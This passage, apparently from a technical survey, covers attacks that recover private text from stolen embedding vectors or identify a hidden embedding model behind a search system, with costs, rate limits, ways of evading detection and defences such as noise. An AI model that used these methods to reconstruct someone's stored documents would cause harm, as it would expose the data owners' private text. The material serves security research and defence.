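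At each step, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters proposes up to 1,000 possible next tokens. The attacker drops candidates that are too similar to each other, so that the list covers a range of meanings. They embed the rest locally, apply the map, and send the best ones to the victim's model. They then refit the map on every pair collected so far:

$$\min_{W}\ \sum_i |e_iW-\tilde e_i|^2+\lambda|W|^2$$

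Here e is the local model's vector for a guess and ẽ is the victim model's. The λ term keeps the weights small, which stops the map from overfitting a few early guesses. This map goes from the attacker's vectors to the victim's, the opposite direction to ALGEN's.

After refitting, the attacker rescores all the candidates, including those they never sent:

$$S=Z(y)+c\cdot Z\big(\cos(eW,\,e^{*})\big)$$

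The stolen vector is e*, and y is the language model's score for the word, which favours grammatical text. Z puts the two scores on the same scale. The weight c is the average cosine between the map's predictions and the vectors that the victim's model returned. While the map is poor, c is low and the language model's score counts for more. The attacker keeps the ten best sentences and repeats the process for up to 32 tokens.

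At the first step the attacker has no map, so it sends the provider 150 guesses. After that, the quota per sentence starts at 40 and shrinks by a fifth with each step. For ten sentences this adds up to about 2,150 queries, close to the average of 2,180 that Kim and colleagues measured. The attacker may test around 300,000 guesses locally, so fewer than one in a hundred reaches the provider.

The map can be accurate with so few queries because it only has to work for one sentence. Kim and colleagues checked this by mapping the true text's local vector and comparing the result with the stolen vector. For text-embedding-3-small, the cosine similarity was 0.61, compared with 0.32 for ALGEN's general map.

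The comparison of the three attacks used 200 MS MARCO passages, with 1,000 pairs from a different collection of web text for vec2text and ALGEN. The scores are ROUGE-L.

| Victim model | vec2text | ALGEN | Zero2Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-embedding-3-small | 8.3 | 13.7 | 25.6 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 8.9 | 14.8 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 8.0 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
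| GTR-base | 9.2 | 14.2 | 18.7 |

Scores on medical abstracts were similar. Zero2Text did best on OpenAI's closed models, so hiding the parameters evidently didn't help there, although the attack doesn't use parameters in any of the four cases. A better local embedding model raised the scores on OpenAI's models to about 29.

A ROUGE-L of 26 indicates a rough paraphrase at best. About a third of the words in the reconstructions appeared in the original, including common words like "the". One original described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation and the heating and ventilation industry. The reconstruction named BACnet and building automation but left out heating. It also added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the building industry. The original doesn't say this, and an attacker can't easily tell such additions from recovered facts.

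### How much a limit helps

The vec2text column is the best evidence that query limits protect text. With 1,000 pairs from unrelated texts, vec2text recovered almost nothing, even though it could still send about 3,100 guesses per vector, and its output for the BACnet text was incoherent. With millions of pairs, the same attack recovered most short texts word for word. An enforced cap of a few thousand texts per customer would therefore limit attackers to partial paraphrases instead of exact text.

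Zero2Text also improved steadily as Kim and colleagues allowed it more queries. ALGEN improved quickly up to about 1,000 pairs and then levelled off, so a cap above that would have little effect on it.

The comparison favors Zero2Text, though. Its 2,180 queries are for one vector, so the 200 passages took about 436,000 queries, while ALGEN used 1,000. With the tokens Zero2Text used on those passages, an attacker could have collected nearly 100,000 more training pairs. Kim and colleagues kept ALGEN and vec2text at 1,000 pairs to follow ALGEN's original set-up, but a real attacker would have no reason to stop at that number.

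An attacker can also do all the querying before stealing the vectors. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a network on 2 million texts and their vectors. The network starts with a blank text, fills in every position at once, then revises them all together, finishing in eight passes without sending any guesses to the embedding model. On 32-token texts, it got 81% of tokens right for the small Qwen3-Embedding model and 79% for Google's EmbeddingGemma. These models are open, so the result may not carry over exactly to commercial ones.

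Xiao points out that rate limits don't stop such an attack. Embedding 2 million texts of 32 tokens each with text-embedding-3-small costs $1.28. That many texts would take about an hour under the rate limit of OpenAI's Build tier and 17 hours under Cohere's. Many honest customers embed that much when they first set up a search system.

### What the queries cost

The table shows estimated fees for attacking text-embedding-3-small at $0.02 per million tokens. The Zero2Text estimate uses the 13,880 tokens per vector that Kim and colleagues measured, and the estimate for vec2text with a full search uses their figure of 82,600. The cheaper version of vec2text uses the five corrections that Elaasar and Lopes allowed. The preparation fee covers vec2text's 5 million training texts and the first guesses.

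| | Zero2Text | vec2text, full search | vec2text, five corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | None | $14 | $14 |
| 1,000 vectors | $0.28 | $1.65 | Under 1 cent |
| A million vectors | $278 | $1,650 | About $3 |
| Time for a million at OpenAI's top limit | 23 hours | 6 days | 16 minutes |

The fees would be 6.5 times higher with text-embedding-3-large. Recovering the text of a million vectors with Zero2Text would then cost about $1,800, still a small sum for the contents of a company's database.

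These times assume that the attacker packs many guesses into each request. At one guess per request, Zero2Text would take five months instead of 23 hours under OpenAI's limit of 10,000 requests a minute. OpenAI recommends packing inputs together to customers who hit the request limit. It also asks customers with heavy traffic to increase it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so going from a million tokens a minute to the top speed takes about an hour and a half.

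Zero2Text is cheaper for an attacker who wants a few hundred particular documents, because it needs no training. For a large database, vec2text is cheaper and recovers much more text, although training its networks adds a few hundred dollars of computing to the fees. Zero2Text also takes time to embed its guesses locally. If the attacker's GPU can embed 10,000 short texts a second, each vector takes half a minute, and a million vectors take about a year.

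Cohere's rate limit counts texts, so a six-token guess uses up as much of it as a long document. That slows this kind of search far more than OpenAI's limit does. At 2,000 texts a minute, Zero2Text would need 18 hours for 1,000 vectors and about two years for a million. But the 5 million texts that vec2text needs could be submitted in 42 hours, and the first guesses in another 42. None of the three attacks has published results on a Cohere model, so these times assume that the attacks would work equally well on one.

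A per-text limit therefore hinders an attacker who searches for each vector separately, but only slightly delays one who trains a network first. An attacker can also train an offline copy of the model and test most guesses on it.

### Logs and bans

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of embedding requests for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. These logs may include the texts themselves. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out, and a thief would probably not ask for it.

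The logs are useful only if someone knows what to look for and checks them in time. On the Build tier, which costs $5 to join, Zero2Text could send all its guesses for 1,000 vectors in about 14 minutes, so a ban the next day would come too late. If a company discovers a theft two months later, the logs may be gone.

Bans also work poorly against organised groups. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its chat models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

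Anthropic still traced the campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronized requests across accounts, and it detected one campaign while it was running. The campaigns lasted long enough to leave a pattern, but someone using one account to recover text from a few hundred stolen vectors leaves much less evidence.

### Telling guesses from ordinary queries

The attacks differ in how suspicious their queries look. A ZSinvert or Zero2Text attacker sends hundreds of sentence fragments that differ only in the last word, then hundreds more that are one word longer, which few customers do. A search box that updates as people type also sends growing fragments, but only one per keystroke. Vec2text's corrections stand out less because each guess is a complete text.

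In a related attack on classifiers, the attacker sends many slight variations of one input until the classifier gets it wrong. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a detector that uses the similarity of successive queries and changes in the classifier's confidence over time. In tests, it caught every attack sequence and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones, while other leading detectors caught 97% and wrongly flagged 42%.

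An embedding provider could look for a similar pattern, such as a series of queries whose vectors close in on a single point. But if the 6% carried over, a provider with 10,000 honest customers would wrongly accuse about 600 of them. The same researchers also found a simple way to fool the similarity measure in an earlier detector, Blacklight. Inversion attackers would presumably look for a way to fool the provider's detector too, and could try mixing guesses for many vectors with random text.

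ALGEN uses 1,000 pairs of texts and embeddings, and vec2text uses millions. An attacker collects them by embedding ordinary texts once each, as a customer indexing documents would, so the provider has no unusual queries to detect.

B4B, Dubiński and colleagues' defence against model copying, might even favour an inversion attacker. It divides the embedding space into buckets and counts how many a customer's vectors have reached. The noise it adds to their vectors grows exponentially with that count. Someone training vec2text would reach many buckets and get noisy vectors. A Zero2Text attacker working on one stolen vector would soon be sending guesses whose vectors fall in a small region, so B4B would add little noise to them.

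Another part of B4B looks more useful here. It changes each account's vectors differently, for example by shuffling the order of the numbers, to stop copiers from pooling vectors from several accounts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on image models and didn't design it against inversion, but it would also stop a thief from comparing their own guesses with vectors from the victim's account.

Suppose the toy model swaps the first two numbers of each vector for the victim's account and leaves the thief's unchanged. The victim stores "The invoice is overdue" as (1, 2, 2). The thief's account returns that vector for "Payment is late", so the thief gets a perfect score for the wrong text. The victim's searches still work, because reordering the numbers in every vector the same way doesn't change the cosines between vectors.

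Customers would lose the ability to share vectors with each other or to use published ones. The protection would also depend on keeping the victim's texts separate from their vectors. Chen and colleagues tried ALGEN on ada-002 vectors whose numbers had been shuffled, and its ROUGE-L fell only from 38 to 34, because a linear map can undo a shuffle. But fitting that map requires pairs of texts and vectors made with the victim's own account, and a thief can't buy those from the provider.

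## Recovering text with no queries or an unidentified model: vec2vec and related attacks

A thief may be unable to query the model that produced a set of stolen vectors because it is private or, like Cohere's v2 models, retired. The thief may not even know which model it was. The thief can still learn something about the text, either from a few texts that leaked along with their vectors or from the arrangement of the vectors alone.

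### Training a surrogate on leaked pairs

In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who has a few thousand leaked text-vector pairs and wants to read other vectors from the same model. The attacker's surrogate for that model consists of an ordinary open embedding model, GTR-base in the main tests, followed by an adapter, a small layer that turns GTR-base's vectors into imitations of the victim's. The open model stays as it is, and the attacker trains only the adapter, by minimising

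$$L=\mathrm{MSE}(E_P,E_S)+\frac{1}{N^2}\,|Q_P-Q_S|^2$$

E_P contains the victim model's vectors for N leaked texts, and E_S contains the surrogate's imitations of them. MSE is the average squared difference between the two. Q_P and Q_S contain the cosine similarities between every pair of texts in the batch, so the second term penalises a surrogate that gets those similarities wrong.

The attacker also trains a decoder, as in ALGEN. It is trained on the leaked pairs and a larger set of outside texts that the attacker embeds with the surrogate. A decoder trained mostly on imitation vectors may do badly on real ones, so the attacker adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the two, and trains the adapter to produce imitations that the discriminator classifies as real. The whole process takes about 15 hours.

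Huang and colleagues tried this with 8,000 leaked pairs on three embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. These are the ROUGE-L scores for ada-002:

| Texts | Average length in words | Decoder trained on leaked pairs only | Full attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia questions and answers | 18 | 14.3 | 22.3 |
| Film reviews | 21 | 11.3 | 19.9 |
| News | 28 | 6.1 | 12.7 |

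These reconstructions are weak. One that scores 22 usually has the right subject and a few of the right words, and the news score is not far above the 7 that ALGEN's decoder got from random vectors. When the attacker's outside texts were casual chat instead of texts like the victim's, the scores on Wikipedia and film reviews fell by only about two points.

The number of leaked pairs matters more than the choice of surrogate. Huang and colleagues compared their surrogate with an ideal one that returned the victim model's own vectors. The attack reached about half the ideal result with 2,000 pairs, more than 70% with 8,000, and nearly all of it with 16,000. Changing the surrogate made almost no difference, and starting from the victim's own model helped only slightly. Hiding the model's name therefore gives little protection once enough pairs have leaked.

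The results were much more alarming in a test on hospital notes, where the attacker had 4,000 leaked pairs from Sentence-BERT, an open embedding model, and tried to recover the first sentence of each note. The attack recovered 99% of patients' ages, 99% of their sexes, 79% of diseases and 65% of medical histories. A decoder trained on those pairs alone recovered 8% of the ages.

I would treat these figures with caution, since the sample outputs look odd.

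The reconstructions match the originals almost word for word, except for synonyms such as "a past of cardiomyopathy" for "a history of cardiomyopathy" and "different mental status" for "altered mental status". Reconstructions in the other tests are far less accurate. The attack trains on altered copies of the leaked texts, and a decoder trained on altered copies of the test sentences would produce similar output. Opening sentences of hospital notes are also very formulaic, and that alone may explain the accuracy.

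### A second test with different pairs

Kim and colleagues compared this attack with Zero2Text, using the same 1,000 pairs of general web text, and it did worst of the four methods. Its ROUGE-L was between 5 and 7 on every model, including OpenAI's two current ones. For the passage about the building-automation protocol BACnet, it produced a sentence about a preview program for high school kids.

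The adapter seems to have learned nothing. When Kim and colleagues passed the true text through it, its output had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with the real text-embedding-3-small vector and 0.006 with the text-embedding-3-large one, about the same as two random directions. ALGEN's linear map reached 0.32 and 0.28 from the same number of pairs, so the pairs contained usable information.

This test changed both the number of pairs and their subject matter, so the cause of the failure is hard to identify. Huang and colleagues had scored 13.7 on Sentence-BERT with only 500 pairs, but those came from the same kind of text as the targets. Pairs from a real leak would normally cover the same subjects as the unread vectors, because both would come from the same database. The retest counts against this attack, but a thief with leaked pairs could instead use ALGEN, which also needs no queries once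 it has the pairs.

### Why vectors alone might be enough

Jha and colleagues designed their attack, vec2vec, for a thief with no paired data. It translates vectors from an unknown model into the space of a model the thief can run. It relies on the idea that models trained in similar ways on similar data arrange texts in similar patterns, even if the numbers in their vectors look unrelated.

The toy model from earlier gave "The invoice is overdue" the vector (2, 1, 2), "Payment is late" (1, 2, 2) and "The cat is asleep" (2, −2, −1). Suppose a second model gives the same texts (−1, 2, 2), (−2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, −1), which are the first model's vectors rotated by a quarter turn. Rotation doesn't change cosines, so both models have 0.89 for invoice and payment, 0 for invoice and cat, and −0.44 for payment and cat.

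A thief with the first model's three unlabelled vectors could run the second model on the three sentences and compare the pairwise cosines in the two sets. Only the invoice vector has cosines of 0.89 and 0 with the others, so the thief could label it, and then the other two.

Real attacks are harder because the thief has only texts of the same general kind, not the same texts, and the patterns match only roughly. A 2024 conjecture called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that large enough vision models converge on the same representation of the world. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for text, in which the shared pattern is close enough for a network to learn the translation without any matched pairs.

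### How vec2vec learns to translate

Vec2vec has an input adapter and an output adapter for each of the two embedding models, and one network T that both models share. To translate a stolen vector u from model 1 to model 2, it computes

$$F(u)=B_2\big(T(A_1(u))\big)$$

A₁ converts u into a shared space, T processes it there, and B₂ converts the result into a vector like those model 2 returns. A matching sequence converts model 2's vectors into vectors like model 1's.

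Without pairs, the attacker can't check a translation against the right answer, so they train vec2vec to satisfy several conditions that a correct translation would meet. The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as in Huang and colleagues' attack, and penalises translations that a discriminator can tell apart from real vectors of model 2. It also penalises vectors in the shared space when a discriminator can tell which model they came from.

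A translator could pass these tests and still be useless, for example by turning the vectors of tax emails into convincing vectors for football reports. The cycle-consistency loss penalizes the translator if a vector sent to the other model's space and back doesn't return to where it started. A similar reconstruction loss applies to vectors sent into the shared space and back to the same model's space. These losses stop the translator from discarding information, but it could still satisfy both while consistently swapping tax and football.

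The distance-preserving loss makes such a swap difficult because it penalises any change in how similar two texts are. Tax emails have to stay near invoices and far from match results after translation. In a test on two open models, GTE and GTR, vec2vec's translations matched the right text 91% of the time. Removing any one of the distance-preserving loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space cut this to 0%.

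### How well the translations match

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million vectors from each model. The texts were 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and no passage was used for both models. To test a translator, they translated the vector of a new text and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the other model belonged to the same text. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries.

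The five main models have between 109 and 278 million parameters. GTE, E5 and Stella were built from BERT, GTR from T5, and Granite from RoBERTa. The table gives the range of results across model pairs. The tweet test had 800 candidates instead of 8,192.

| Models | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different backbones, vec2vec | 82–100% | 53–100% | 1–60% |
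| Different backbones, no translation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both from BERT, vec2vec | 99–100% | 91–100% | 46–100% |
| Both from BERT, no translation | 99–100% | 89–100% | 59–100% |

The BERT rows are an exception to the rule that vectors from different models can't be compared. Models built from the same backbone still produced vectors similar enough for a thief to match texts without translation, and on medical records translation usually made the matching worse. A thief who correctly guessed the victim's backbone might be able to skip vec2vec. This gives providers another reason to keep the backbone secret, although it is unclear whether commercial models stay as close to their backbones.

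Medical records were much harder to match. For 11 of the 14 pairs with different backbones, the right record ranked first less than 30% of the time. For the two worst pairs, GTR to E5 and E5 to GTR, the rate was 1%, about 80 times better than chance.

The medical test doesn't quite match a real theft, though. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on Wikipedia vectors from both models and then applied them to medical vectors. A thief who can't query the victim's model has no Wikipedia vectors from it and would have to train on the stolen medical vectors, along with vectors they make themselves from texts they think are similar. That might do better than the test's 1–60% if the thief has plenty of medical text, and worse if they don't know what the database contains.

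Vec2vec also worked with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, by far the largest model in the tests. When it translated GTE embeddings to Qwen, the right text ranked first among 1,024 candidates 92% of the time, compared with 88% in the other direction. CLIP, the image-and-caption model, was harder to match, with results ranging from 0% to 72% depending on the other model and the direction.

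### Reading the translated vectors

A correct match means only that the translation is closer to the right vector than to 8,191 others. The thief doesn't have those candidates to compare against. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target was between 0.74 and 0.92, so the thief would have to recover text from inexact vectors.

A thief can also use the translated vectors to guess attributes of the text. Jha and colleagues embedded the names of 2,673 diseases and other conditions with the thief's model, then found the ten closest to each translated medical record. When the two models had different backbones, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records. The same method succeeded for 76% to 100% of records when it used the models' own vectors instead of translations. A thief could perhaps use this to estimate how common a disease is in a database, but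 not to diagnose a particular patient with any confidence.

To recover text, they ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors. ZSinvert sends its guesses to the thief's own model, so the victim's provider can't limit or log them. GPT-4o then judged the recovered text with the same kind of yes-or-no question as in ZSinvert's own tests. For the best pairs of models, the answer was yes for 80% of 50 Enron emails and 67% of 50 tweets.

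The recovered text is fragmentary. An email asking for approval of an expense report became a mention of an upcoming expense statement, and one with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a garbled line about an employee's complaint to the public. Other recovered texts included names, dates, outages and lunch orders.

### How many vectors and how much luck

Vec2vec needs a large theft. Jha and colleagues reduced the number of GTE vectors in the training set while keeping a million from GTR:

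| GTE vectors | Right text first among 8,192 |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

This version of the attack would threaten a hospital's archive or a mail server, but not a small firm's few thousand documents.

Training takes one to seven days on a GPU, or 20 days for Qwen. A week costs about $124 at the hourly rate that Tamber and colleagues paid. The greater problem is that training often fails. In a test with different random starting points, 14 of 15 runs for related models reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, but only 3 of 15 did for unrelated models. Jha and colleagues dealt with this by training several times and keeping the best result.

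A thief would have trouble doing the same, because without known pairs they can't measure which run or which training settings are best. In the GTE-to-GTR test, vec2vec with untuned settings matched 0% of texts. The thief could invert a few translated vectors from each run and see which outputs make sense, but ZSinvert's language model tends to produce plausible sentences whatever vector it is given.

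Other work suggests that geometry alone can indicate whether an alignment is correct. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) rotate one model's vectors to overlap as much as possible with another's. Their search often gets stuck, but a high overlap score usually meant a correct alignment, so they could restart until they got a high score. This worked on small image classifiers, but for more complex spaces, such as CLIP's, they often still needed known pairs of matching vectors.

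### A simpler and more reliable version

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, removes most of the luck by assuming that the translation is essentially a rotation, like the quarter turn in the toy example. The attack has no discriminators and goes as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector from each set and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters and calculate the cosines between the cluster centres.
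3. Find the way of pairing up the two models' clusters that makes the two tables of cosines agree best. This is the trick from the toy example, with clusters in place of sentences.
4. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times, since any one attempt may go wrong, and describe each vector by its similarity to all the paired centres.
5. Match each stolen vector with the average of the 50 most similar vectors on the other side, and calculate the rotation that best fits these approximate pairs.
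6. Apply the rotation, match again, and recalculate, 50 to 100 times. A last round uses 500 clusters to correct any remaining bias.

Dar used the same five main models and 60,000 texts from Natural Questions. Setting aside 8,192 texts for testing left about 26,000 training vectors from each model, roughly half of what vec2vec needed for good results. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary CPU. The right text ranked first 96% to 100% of the time for all 20 combinations of source and target model. On GTR to E5, the simpler method got 98%, compared with 84% for vec2vec.

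Repeated runs gave nearly identical results, except that the method sometimes settled on a worse answer for GTR and GTE. Even then it matched about 90% of texts, and using 30 clusters instead of 20 made these worse answers rare. A thief therefore has much less need to pick the best of several runs.

Dar didn't repeat the tests on tweets, medical records or emails, so it is unclear whether the rotation works on unfamiliar text. Both sets of vectors also came from the same collection, which favours a method that depends on finding the same clusters in each. A thief who compared a law firm's vectors with vectors of Wikipedia text would find different clusters. The method as described assumes that both models return vectors of the same length, so the thief would need to choose a model that matches.

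### Commercial models

Dar suggests that a thief could use this kind of alignment against unknown proprietary models, but neither Dar nor Jha and colleagues tested one. The experiment would be cheap, since embedding 26,000 short texts with text-embedding-3-small costs a few cents.

The closest evidence comes from research on merging databases. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to match vectors of the same document across two collections that share some documents but use different embedding models. They use only the vectors and 15 to 30 known matches. The models include OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed.

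Their method describes each vector by its distances to some of the known matches and proposes a link when two vectors in different collections have similar descriptions. It repeats this with many different selections of matches and treats each proposal as a vote. Links with many votes join the known matches for the next round.

With 15 known matches and a 30% overlap between two collections of scientific abstracts, the method found 88% of the shared documents in the Mistral and OpenAI vectors, and 84% of its links were correct. On 5.4 million documents, with 30 known matches, it found 69% of the shared documents, and 94% of its links were correct. That run took 55 minutes on one GPU.

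This method can only recognise documents that the attacker already has, so it isn't an inversion attack. But a thief could embed public filings or previously leaked emails with any model and find out which of them the victim holds. The thief would then have thousands of text-vector pairs from a model they have never queried, which is what ALGEN needs to attack the rest of the database.

Chen and colleagues also found a possible obstacle to vec2vec when they compared distances between texts in Mistral's and OpenAI's models. For texts that were close together in Mistral's model, the two sets of distances had a correlation above 0.8 on one collection. For texts far apart, the correlation fell to nearly zero. This could be a problem for mini-vec2vec, which begins by comparing a few broad clusters that tend to be far apart. Cluster centres average over many texts and may be more stable than single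 documents, so the method might still work on commercial models, but its results on five open models don't show whether it does.

### Identifying the model behind a search system

An attacker may be able to identify the model that made a set of vectors even if the operator keeps it secret to protect them. A thief who has one text and its stolen vector can embed the text with each likely model and see which returns that vector. Raelijohn and colleagues showed in July 2026 that an attacker can also identify the model without seeing any vectors, using only the documents that a search system returns. They call this an embedding inference attack.

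The attacker types queries into the system and sees the top three or five documents, without their scores or order. They need to have the same documents, which is realistic for a service that searches Wikipedia or a school's public help pages, and a list of candidate models that includes the right one. They index the documents with every candidate, run the same query on each, and compare the results with the Jaccard index:

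$$J=\frac{|S_v\cap S_c|}{|S_v\cup S_c|}$$

J is the number of documents that both the victim's system and the candidate returned, divided by the number that either returned. If the victim returns documents A, B and C and a candidate returns A, B and D, J is 2/4, or 0.5. The attacker eliminates any candidate that scores below 1 and continues until one is left.

The candidates were 13 open models: six versions of E5, two English and three multilingual models from the Sentence-BERT family, GTR-base, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. Each was used in turn as the victim model. The documents were 7,400 MS MARCO passages and 585 answers from a Quebec homework-help service.

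Ordinary questions often fail to distinguish the models, because any good model finds the obvious passage. Raelijohn and colleagues therefore also wrote 33 unusual queries: random strings of letters, instructions such as "Short answer only", and questions about the system itself, such as who developed it. No document answers these well, so small differences between the models determine which documents rank highest. The table shows the number of queries that could distinguish all the models. A reranker is a second model that reorders the first 25 results and keeps the best few.

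| Queries | Tried | Top 3 | Top 3 with reranker | Top 5 | Top 5 with reranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated questions | 7,433 | 1,249 | 1,860 | 4,547 | 4,877 |
| Random strings | 11 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Instructions | 11 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Questions about the system | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

One well-chosen query can therefore be enough to identify the model. The attacker can find it in advance, without accessing the victim's system, by looking for a query on which every candidate model returns different documents. Showing users more results makes the attack easier because the models can differ in more places.

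The attack also worked with three candidate models on AnythingLLM, a free program for building chatbots that search a user's documents. The chatbot usually refused to answer random strings, but the attacker needed only the retrieved passages, which the program still displayed.

### Defences against identification

Raelijohn and colleagues tested a similarity threshold, which hides any document whose cosine similarity with the query is too low. The table gives the number of queries that still distinguished the models when the system returned up to three documents. The last two columns give mean reciprocal rank, a measure of search quality that is higher when the first relevant result appears nearer the top of the first ten.

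| Minimum cosine | Generated questions (of 7,433) | Unusual queries (of 33) | Search quality, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Search quality, LaBSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,249 | 33 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 30 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 0 | 30.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 0 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 | 20.9 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 stops the unusual queries and barely affects all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular English model, though it damages LaBSE, a multilingual one. At that threshold, 580 ordinary questions still work, and the attacker needs only one or a few. Even at 0.75, which reduces all-MiniLM-L6-v2's search quality by a third, eight of the questions still work.

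The right threshold also depends on the model. E5-large-v2 lost no search quality at 0.75, but only because the threshold removed an average of one of the first 1,000 documents, since this model gives high cosines even to poor matches.

Raelijohn and colleagues discuss two other defences without testing them. A chatbot could hide the passages it retrieves, but then users couldn't check its sources. It could also mix random documents into the results, which might make its answers worse.

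The attack eliminates a candidate model after one mismatch. A vector database with an approximate index sometimes misses a true nearest match, so the attacker could discard the right model. Accepting the candidate with the highest average score would be safer. Systems also split documents into passages in different ways, and the tests didn't measure how a wrong guess about the splitting would affect the results.

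Raelijohn and colleagues also did not include any commercial models, which they leave to future work. Adding them to the candidate list would be easy, because anyone with an account can embed the documents. Embedding 7,400 passages with text-embedding-3-large would cost about 7 cents. If the hidden model turns out to be commercial, the attacker can query it and use vec2text on any stolen vectors.

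## Adding noise to the vectors as a defence

A customer worried about theft can alter its vectors before storing them. The simplest way is to add a small random number to each number in the vector. Search needs only a text's approximate position, but recovering the exact wording depends on fine detail, so a modest amount of noise might ruin the attack and barely affect search.

### How far noise moves a vector

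Researchers usually draw the random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, centred on zero. Its standard deviation σ is the typical size of each number. For a vector of d numbers, the noise as a whole has a length of about σ√d. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the cosine between an original vector of length 1 and its noisy version:

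$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2 d}}$$

GTR-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so noise with σ = 0.01 gives σ²d = 0.0768 and a cosine of 0.96 with the original vector. At σ = 0.1, σ²d is 7.68 and the cosine is 0.34, because the noise is 2.8 times as long as the vector. The same σ lowers the cosine more when vectors have more dimensions. At σ = 0.01, the cosine is 0.93 for 1,536 dimensions and 0.87 for 3,072.

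Search is less sensitive to noise than these cosines suggest. A document's score is the dot product of its vector with the query's, so only the noise along the query's direction changes it. The size of that noise is about σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. With σ = 0.01, scores move by about 0.01, which seldom changes the order of the results much. With σ = 0.1, about 30 documents in a million would gain 0.4 or more by chance and displace the relevant ones.

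Exact reconstruction needs much finer distinctions. In Morris and colleagues' example of the glass artist Nabo Gass, the second guess had the wrong birthday and birthplace, but its cosine with the stolen vector was 0.99, so the two were only about 0.14 apart. Noise of 0.01 has a length of 0.28, which would hide the difference that vec2text uses to correct such mistakes. A perfect guess would score about 0.96 instead of 1, so the attacker could no longer be sure it was right.

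### What noise did to vec2text

Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR-base vectors of 32-token texts and ran vec2text with ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality on 15 BEIR collections. The table shows their averages, on a scale of 0 to 100, alongside the cosine from the formula above.

| σ | Cosine with the original | Search quality (nDCG@10) | vec2text's BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
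| 0 | 1 | 30.2 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 30.2 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 29.6 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With noise of 0.01, search quality fell by 2%, while BLEU fell to 13% of its former level. The main text of the paper also states that noise of 0.1 preserves search and lowers BLEU by 10%, but that much noise would destroy a customer's search system. The 0.1 is almost certainly a slip, because the appendix table gives that result for 0.001 and the arithmetic agrees with the table.

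The 2% loss is an average. At a noise level of 0.01, search scores fell by less than 1% on Quora questions but by 6% on Robust04, a collection of news articles. Cutting every document to 32 tokens also lowered all the scores.

Seputis and Langerak repeated the experiment on five of the collections and also found 0.01 to be the best compromise. They warn that a customer has to tune σ carefully, because a badly chosen value can easily harm search.

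In both experiments, the attack model was trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training it on noisy vectors might improve the attack, and that even when the BLEU score is low, an attacker can still learn less detailed information, such as which area of medicine a note concerns.

### Why guessing attacks tolerate noise

Zhang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on noisy stolen vectors and measured token F1 on web passages:

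| Embedding model | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 61.7 | 60.2 | 30.3 |
| GTE | 50.4 | 49.6 | 30.0 |
| GTE-Qwen | 53.0 | 54.3 | 37.8 |
| GTR | 52.3 | 53.8 | 32.2 |

Noise of 0.01 made almost no difference to ZSinvert. The method ranks guesses by their similarity to a vector, much as a search system ranks documents, so noise that preserves search rankings mostly preserves ZSinvert's rankings too. Noise of 0.1 roughly halved the F1 on Contriever but would make the vectors useless for search. The remaining F1 of about 30 may come largely from common words, but there is no score for random vectors to compare it with.

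Noise can hide a document's exact wording, which ZSinvert rarely recovers anyway. It probably can't hide the document's subject from an attacker while still letting a search system find the document by subject.

### Learning to remove the noise

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, tried the stronger attack that Morris and colleagues had not tried. Their attacker can query the embedding model but sees only vectors with noise of 0.01 added.

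Inverting the vectors is harder for vec2text when the vectors of its guesses are noisy as well as the database. The stolen vector and each guess's vector contain separate noise, so the difference between them contains noise of length 0.39 instead of 0.28. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't.

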